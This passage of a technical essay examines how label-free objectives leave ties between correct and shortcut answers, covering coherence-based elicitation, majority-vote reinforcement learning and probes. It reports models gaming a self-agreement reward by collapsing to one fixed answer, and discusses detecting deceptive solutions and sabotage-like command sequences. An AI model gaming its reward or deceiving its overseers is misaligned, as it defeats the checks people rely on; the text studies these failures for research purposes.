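The check also depends on the assumed architecture. The program looks for a single map from digits to names, which describes a network shared across images. For the exclusive-or of two bits, it reports one shortcut, while a network that reads both images at once has fifteen. Finding no shortcuts for a shared network therefore doesn't guarantee that a model that reads the whole input has none.

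When the program finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended map, fixes that output to its intended concept, and searches again. Each repair is in effect a concept label. The four tasks with digits each needed one or two repairs. Kandinsky, which the researchers had cut down to 8 outputs, needed 8, and BDD-OIA needed 21 for its 21 outputs. So for these two tasks, the repair amounted to labelling every concept, which the designer had hoped to avoid.

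The procedure failed on CLE4EVR and on SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the driving task. Takemura and colleagues say the SDD-OIA failure is consistent with the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair. But the hardness result concerns how few labels suffice, and labelling every output always leaves one map. Each round fixes an output that no earlier round had fixed, so the procedure should finish after at most as many rounds as there are outputs, which is 8 for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA. Takemura and colleagues allowed 100 rounds, so the failures may come from the implementation or from how they encoded these tasks.

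### What training prefers

If training prefers some of the tied groundings to others, this defeats none of the three premises. It only changes the odds.

Xu's trained models are the most detailed evidence on which tied readings training picks. All 94 shortcuts on digit arithmetic were on products equal to 0, and none were on the twelve answers that Xu had marked as ambiguous for a shared network. Xu checked 40,000 combinations of a trained model and an example, and found no shortcuts in the 34,800 where relabelling connects all the solutions for the answer.

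A control with separate networks for the two digits gave almost the same result, with 101 such errors, again all at one answer, and again none at the twelve ambiguous answers. Separate networks can relabel each position independently, so this architecture allowed more errors than before, but training did not produce them. Xu concludes that one has to distinguish what the symmetries permit, what the architecture can represent and what the optimiser selects.

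The empty answers are weak evidence that training prefers intended concepts over swapped ones, though. With complete data, only the right digits fit every example under either architecture, so the optimiser had no tie between complete groundings to break. The twelve answers are ambiguous individually, but the other training examples resolve the ambiguity.

Xu's second experiment does involve a rule with symmetries. Twenty models learned the matching rule of CLE4EVR from synthetic inputs. They made 20,223 errors that left the answer correct, about a thousand per model. In every case, relabelling the values turned the wrong solution into the right one. This was guaranteed, because relabelling connects all solutions of that rule, but the experiment also shows that such errors are common when the rule permits them.

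When whole groundings tie, there is little evidence that training favors the correct one. The shared networks that van Krieken and colleagues trained on the exclusive-or of two bits learned the flip about half the time. The models that learned their own rule for the parity of a sum strongly favored a shortcut.

A preference for the intended reading must therefore come from something that already treats the readings differently, such as starting weights from earlier training on labelled digits or, in a language model, on human text. A designer can test for this preference by repeating the training. If ten runs out of ten end at the intended reading, that rules out even odds, since ten fair coin flips all land on heads only once in 1,024 tries, but the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The result may also change with the data set, the network or the optimiser,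 because the objective does not favour the intended reading.

Counting the successful runs also requires concept labels, since all the runs have the same score. A designer who has labels can use them directly to select a run with the right concepts. Without labels, the designer has to assume that the preference carries over from a task where someone else had them.

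## Supervising a more capable model without labels

Labelling a digit image takes a person a few seconds, so digit labels are scarce only because of their cost. For a long mathematical proof or a large program, there may be nobody who can supply a reliable label, even if an AI system can judge the work correctly. A developer who wants that system to report its judgment has unlabelled questions and a few relations that the answers must satisfy, much like a designer who has pairs of digit images and the rules of addition. The argument that the developer faces the same kind of tie has four steps, which are not equally secure:

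1. *People cannot label what only the model can judge.* This is an assumption about future systems. Experiments can only imitate the situation, because researchers need the correct answers to score the result.
2. *Training must then rely on coherence, meaning how well the model's answers fit together.* Nobody has proved this, and it is too strong as stated. Developers may have labels for easier questions, and later events settle some of the hard ones.
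3. *If several complete sets of answers are equally coherent, coherence cannot select the true one.* The invariance argument proves this, but only where the tie exists. Farquhar and colleagues proved a tie for the loss of contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a model's activations. For coherence in general, the tie is an analogy with digits and traffic lights.
4. *Something other than coherence then decides which set the model adopts.* This follows if the tie exists and training ends at one set. Only experiments can show what decides.

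Labels for easy questions only partly weaken the second step. They rule out a model that swaps true and false everywhere, but not one that answers easy questions correctly and repeats popular opinion on hard ones. Whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones as intended depends on what the model already tends to learn, so the same unknown factor still partly determines which model training produces.

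### Labels that predict one another

The most successful label-free method so far is internal coherence maximisation, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The method searches for true-or-false labels for a set of statements, and gives a set of labels D the score

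U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each statement xᵢ, the researchers prompt the model with the other statements and their labels and record the probability it assigns to the label yᵢ. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labeled "true". The weight α starts at 50.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up step by step:

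1. Label eight examples at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, preferably an unlabelled one that has a logical relation to examples with labels, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by some amount d, accept it only with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

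The search can revisit examples and correct its early mistakes. It needed an average of two to four steps per example. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels the search found. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models on new examples.

| Task | Asked directly | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Fine-tuned on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
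| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, built around common misconceptions) | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The given labels are the correct answers in every row except the third, where each label is one person's preference. In the last row, the model can do a task that people do badly. Five annotators chose the right post only 60% of the time, but the method scored within a point of training on the correct answers. This experiment is the closest of these to a situation where people cannot provide labels, although the researchers could still check the result because the bloggers had stated their gender.

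The researchers also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained a reward model on those labels and used its scores to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores in this comparison came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus.

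Human labels did better in a direct comparison of the Sonnet reward models. On two difficult test sets, the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached an accuracy of 0.66, while most of the others were close to chance. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the model's existing abilities. They expect the order to reverse for models far better than people at the task, but experiments on current human labels cannot confirm this.

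### What selects the labels

An example in the paper's appendix shows which part of the score breaks the tie. It has four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Consistency requires exactly one statement in each opposing pair to be true, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. One rates honesty and correct code as more harmless, one rates lying and hacking as more harmless, and two are mixed.

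The contradiction count I(D) is zero for all four, so that term has the same kind of symmetry as exclusive-or. Mutual predictability distinguishes them, because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty and with correct code. Swapping all the labels does not change this model, which assigns the swapped labels lower probability. The invariance argument therefore fails here, because it requires every term to keep its value under the swap.

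The pretrained model rules out swaps, as the fixed decoder did for digit images, but building that decoder takes concept labels. The pretrained model gets the equivalent information from its training text, where people have used words like "true" and "harmless" in their ordinary senses many millions of times. So the method needs no labels for the task at hand, but it relies on information that people supplied earlier.

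Two further experiments support this reading. When the search on TruthfulQA began with eight wrong labels, final accuracy dropped only moderately, which suggests that the model's existing concept mattered more than the starting labels. Removing the consistency term made little difference on TruthfulQA, but the term was essential on Alpaca. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict from one another. The researchers attribute their success mainly to mutual predictability. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the consistency term did little by itself in contrast-consistent search.

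The failure on poems supports the same conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and the researchers defined that poem as the better one. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better, and its accuracy was no higher than chance. The intended labels are consistent with each other, and anyone who noticed the rule could predict each label from the others. The search still didn't find them because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

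The researchers compared the method's labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The method's labels led to much better answers when used as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of correctness better. If so, the errors follow a concept that is close to the intended one but differs from it in particular places. Such errors are harder to notice than random ones and do not average out with more data.

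### Coherence as closeness to the pretrained model

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They consider a complete list of answers a₁, a₂, …, one per question, and define its coherence as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole list:

χ = Σ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

If the model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, the order of the questions doesn't matter. Language models obey these rules only approximately. Internal coherence maximisation differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. The definition exactly fits two copies of a model that argue for and against a claim, each revising its case in reply to the other, as a list with two entries.

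Since χ is a log-probability, −χ is the number of bits needed to encode the list using the pretrained model. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the answers with the shortest code. So the theory and the experiments agree on where the information comes from. Qiu and colleagues state that the supervision is already in the pretrained model.

One of their examples shows that the most coherent answers need not be the most accurate. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it. Half of them put mustard on burgers and, independently, half put ketchup on fries, with other sauces making up the rest in each case. The most coherent guess about a stranger is mayonnaise on both, which has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. But mustard and ketchup are each right 35% of the time and mayonnaise only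 30%, so the more coherent guess gets fewer single answers right on average. Coherence also cannot reveal what this particular stranger eats.

### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee concerns a setting with some labels. The developer knows the correct answers to N questions drawn at random and chooses the list that maximises accuracy on them minus a penalty that grows with −χ. Suppose the true answers to all the questions take B bits to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen list on all the questions is then at least

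1 − √[ (4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ].

For B = 100, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 80%. With fewer than about 412 labels it guarantees nothing, because the square root exceeds one. When labels cover a tenth of the questions, the bound guarantees something only if the true answers take less than 0.025 bits each on average. The pretrained model must therefore give the true answers a geometric mean probability above about 98%, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. The guarantee is useful only if the pretrained model already predicts the answers almost perfectly or the developer has many labels.

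Under the main theorem, basing the penalty on the model closest to the distribution that generates the correct answers maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The theorem assumes that δ is extremely small compared with the probability of the answers, which Qiu and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also warn that maximising the lower bound does not necessarily give the best results, and they have not compared their penalty with others in an experiment.

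Without labels, N is zero and the guarantee disappears. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a developer can still maximise coherence alone, because the pretrained model has absorbed its training examples, and that this is equivalent to the version with labels if the number of unlabelled questions is right. Their argument is heuristic, and they state that it is not a proof. It assumes that the training loss is roughly proportional to the error rate and that averages over questions converge as the number of questions grows.

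For questions beyond human ability, the more doubtful assumption is that a pretrained language model is close to the source of correct answers. The model learned from human text, which is close to that source on questions people mostly get right but may contain few or no correct answers to questions nobody can answer. The model may have worked out some of those answers by itself, and coherence could then bring them out, but the theorem doesn't establish that this happens.

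The theory also implies that a different pretrained model would select different answers, because coherence describes how to combine answers but the model determines which ones are selected. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants answers that people can easily follow could use this by measuring coherence under a model of what people find easy to understand.

Their own test used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 100 maths problems at a time. The method repeatedly replaced some of the model's answers with new ones, using its other answers as examples in the prompt. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was higher, at 45.9%, because accuracy varied or fell back during the runs, but picking that round requires correct answers. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set, so the researchers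 drew answers from the model's original state half the time, which ties the result still more closely to the pretrained model. On new problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

### Harder tests of label-free methods

Canavan and colleagues argue that most evaluations of these methods are too easy. In the usual data sets, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false statements are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model can find. They built data sets that each lack one of these properties. They tested prompting methods and linear probes, including a less compute-intensive relative of internal coherence maximisation in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a prompt.

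The experiments used the altered maths problems and the politicians' statements described earlier to make other features more prominent than truth. On the maths problems, a character's agreement with one solution hurt most methods far more than unusual punctuation or a different tense did. In another data set, each online comment could be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all label-free methods except repeated relabelling predicted toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness.

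These failures fit the analogy well. Each data set contains two properties that divide the examples coherently, and the methods mostly pick the one more prominent in the model, regardless of which one the prompt specifies. But prominence is a matter of degree, so the two properties are not exactly tied, and the outcome varies by method.

Developers looking for sabotage would have mostly safe examples, so the researchers tested unequal training sets, using sequences of computer commands that were either safe or an attempt to install malicious software. They scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons between numbers, such as whether one is larger than another, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter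 Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one.

The results on maths were less consistent. Two common types of label-free probe did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced, but they did as well or better when every solution was wrong. The researchers found this surprising because they had expected both kinds of imbalance to do harm, since the method's averaging step should then remove the information about truth.

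The third kind of data set mixed maths problems with political value statements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. The researchers measured the maths problems' share of the total spread in the scores. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds alike and approaches 100% if it stays undecided about politics. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well.

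The first of the "two hopes" in the paper's title is to train a probe on both the label-free loss and labelled easy questions, so that the easy labels exclude irrelevant features. The second is to combine 128 or 256 different probes, in the hope that some of them track the truth. The weights come either from how well the probes agree with one another or from how well they do on the easy questions. These remedies sometimes beat the other methods, as a combination of PCA probes did on the politicians' statements, but no version worked reliably across the tests.

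Weighting probes by agreement favours whatever most of them track, so it should help only if many of them track truth. Labels on easy questions add information that coherence lacks, but whether they help depends on how the model generalises from them. The tests did not include fine-tuning methods, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the data sets are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. They also note that a developer with no labels would not see any of these failures, because they don't show up in the training signal.

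### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A popular kind of label-free training in 2025 and 2026 uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Normally a checker sets the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. Without labels, the reward can come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers.

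In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematical text, by sampling 32 solutions to each maths problem and rewarding those with the most common final answer. Peak accuracy on new competition problems was about twice the original model's. On two of the three training sets, accuracy matched that of training with the correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy from training with correct answers kept improving.

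This reward depends only on how often the sampled answers coincide, so its expected value stays exactly the same if the possible answers are renamed one-to-one, even with a different renaming for every problem. For example, a model that answers 12 in 50% of samples, 15 in 30% and 20 in the rest gets the same expected reward if 12 and 15 are swapped. The reward therefore contains no information about which answer is right, and any improvement in accuracy has to come from the model's starting point.

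*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives the corresponding result for training. Rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to one, whether or not that answer is true. This explains both the early gains and the limit. Suppose a model answers two problems correctly 60% of the time and a third correctly 30% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to the third 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%. If the model learns to always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 67%, but its answer to the third problem is now always wrong.

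The model collapses because giving one fixed answer to every problem guarantees that it agrees with itself, which earns the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost any prompt. In the terms used for concepts, the model has merged all the problems, and the reward penalises this no more than it penalises a swap. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder form, in which the reasoning remains orderly but the model puts the same wrong answer in the box used by the checker. Scores on four maths benchmarks dropped sharply, while scores on coding and general knowledge barely changed.

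Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first was to stop training at the right moment, which they could identify using correct answers for 1% of the training problems. The second was to take majority answers once from the original model and never update them, which was stable and worked about as well. The third, which needs no correct answers, was to train only on the one-third of problems where the original model's answers agreed most, and accuracy kept improving for three passes through the data. All three remedies use labels or keep the model near its starting point.

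Rewards for confidence show the same split. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), accuracy rose with confidence for two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on maths problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite under longer training in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles. Rewarding the model's own certainty led to collapse in every setting, and the majority reward helped only the Qwen models with extra maths training. For a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, the majority reward brought temporary gains, then collapse after 500 steps.

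Their experiments with wrong labels show the role of the starting point even more clearly. They replaced the correct answer of some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On maths and science, the Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while the Llama models got worse once half were wrong. With labels that bad, most of the Qwen models' gains must have come from abilities they already had.

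Rahman and colleagues then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. After this training, the majority reward did improve the model. However, they had kept only worked solutions whose final answer was correct, so the training used labels before the label-free stage began.

The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reviews many refinements of the majority reward, including one that monitors whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote. It concludes that consensus provides "no independent guarantee of correctness". The comparison between digits and language models is more than an analogy for both the majority reward and the loss of contrast-consistent search, because one can prove that each objective gives a correct solution and a shortcut the same score.

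### Whether language leaves any exact tie

A critic can object that majority votes and negation are unusually poor sources of information. Real statements are related in many other ways. For example, a false claim about a chemical reaction conflicts with claims about energy, prices and laboratory practice, and a permutation would be very unlikely to preserve all these relations at once. The invariance argument needs an exact symmetry, so without one it proves nothing about a language model that has learned these relations.

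*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* suggests that mutual predictability enforces many probabilistic relations that no one could write down as rules. On three tasks, its method comes within about a point of training on correct labels. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related maths problems. A small judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probability. But when the judge saw the solutions in a group together, the honest ones raised each other's probability more than the deceptive ones did. The researchers suggest this is because a deceptive argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with related arguments.

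They go further and claim that being plausible across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment does not show this equivalence, because GPT-5 wrote the errors on request. They concede that it is unclear whether the signal would catch deception a model learned through training.

The critic is right that the theorem does not cover this case, but other sets of answers besides the true one can still be coherent without a symmetry, as the example with "and" and "or" showed for statements about cats. For strict logical relations, the true answers are the only consistent ones exactly when the relations alone determine every answer. The critic's hope is therefore well founded in much of mathematics, where the steps of a calculation determine the result. But logical relations alone cannot determine whether cats lay eggs, because the answer depends on how cats happen to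 be. A relation such as "mammals rarely lay eggs" helps, but it is itself a fact about the world that somebody had to observe and that the model took from text.

When relations between answers hold only with some probability, two sets of answers will rarely have exactly equal scores. The highest-scoring set can still be wrong, as it was when the reward for using concepts evenly favoured a shortcut. The greatest risk is probably that the answers well-informed people would give score highest. Those answers agree with the truth wherever people can check, they are as coherent as human knowledge, and a model trained on human text is likely to represent them well. The true answers outscore them only if the model has found relations that expose the human errors and gives those relations more weight than the patterns in its training text.

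Qiu and colleagues are optimistic about supervision without labels. They note that false ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery, have usually been exposed by conflict with new observations and principles, and they argue that the pretrained model already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable. They leave open whether these signals determine a unique best set of answers. Their historical cases depended on new observations, which add information from outside the existing set of beliefs, and a model that only rearranges its own answers receives no such information.
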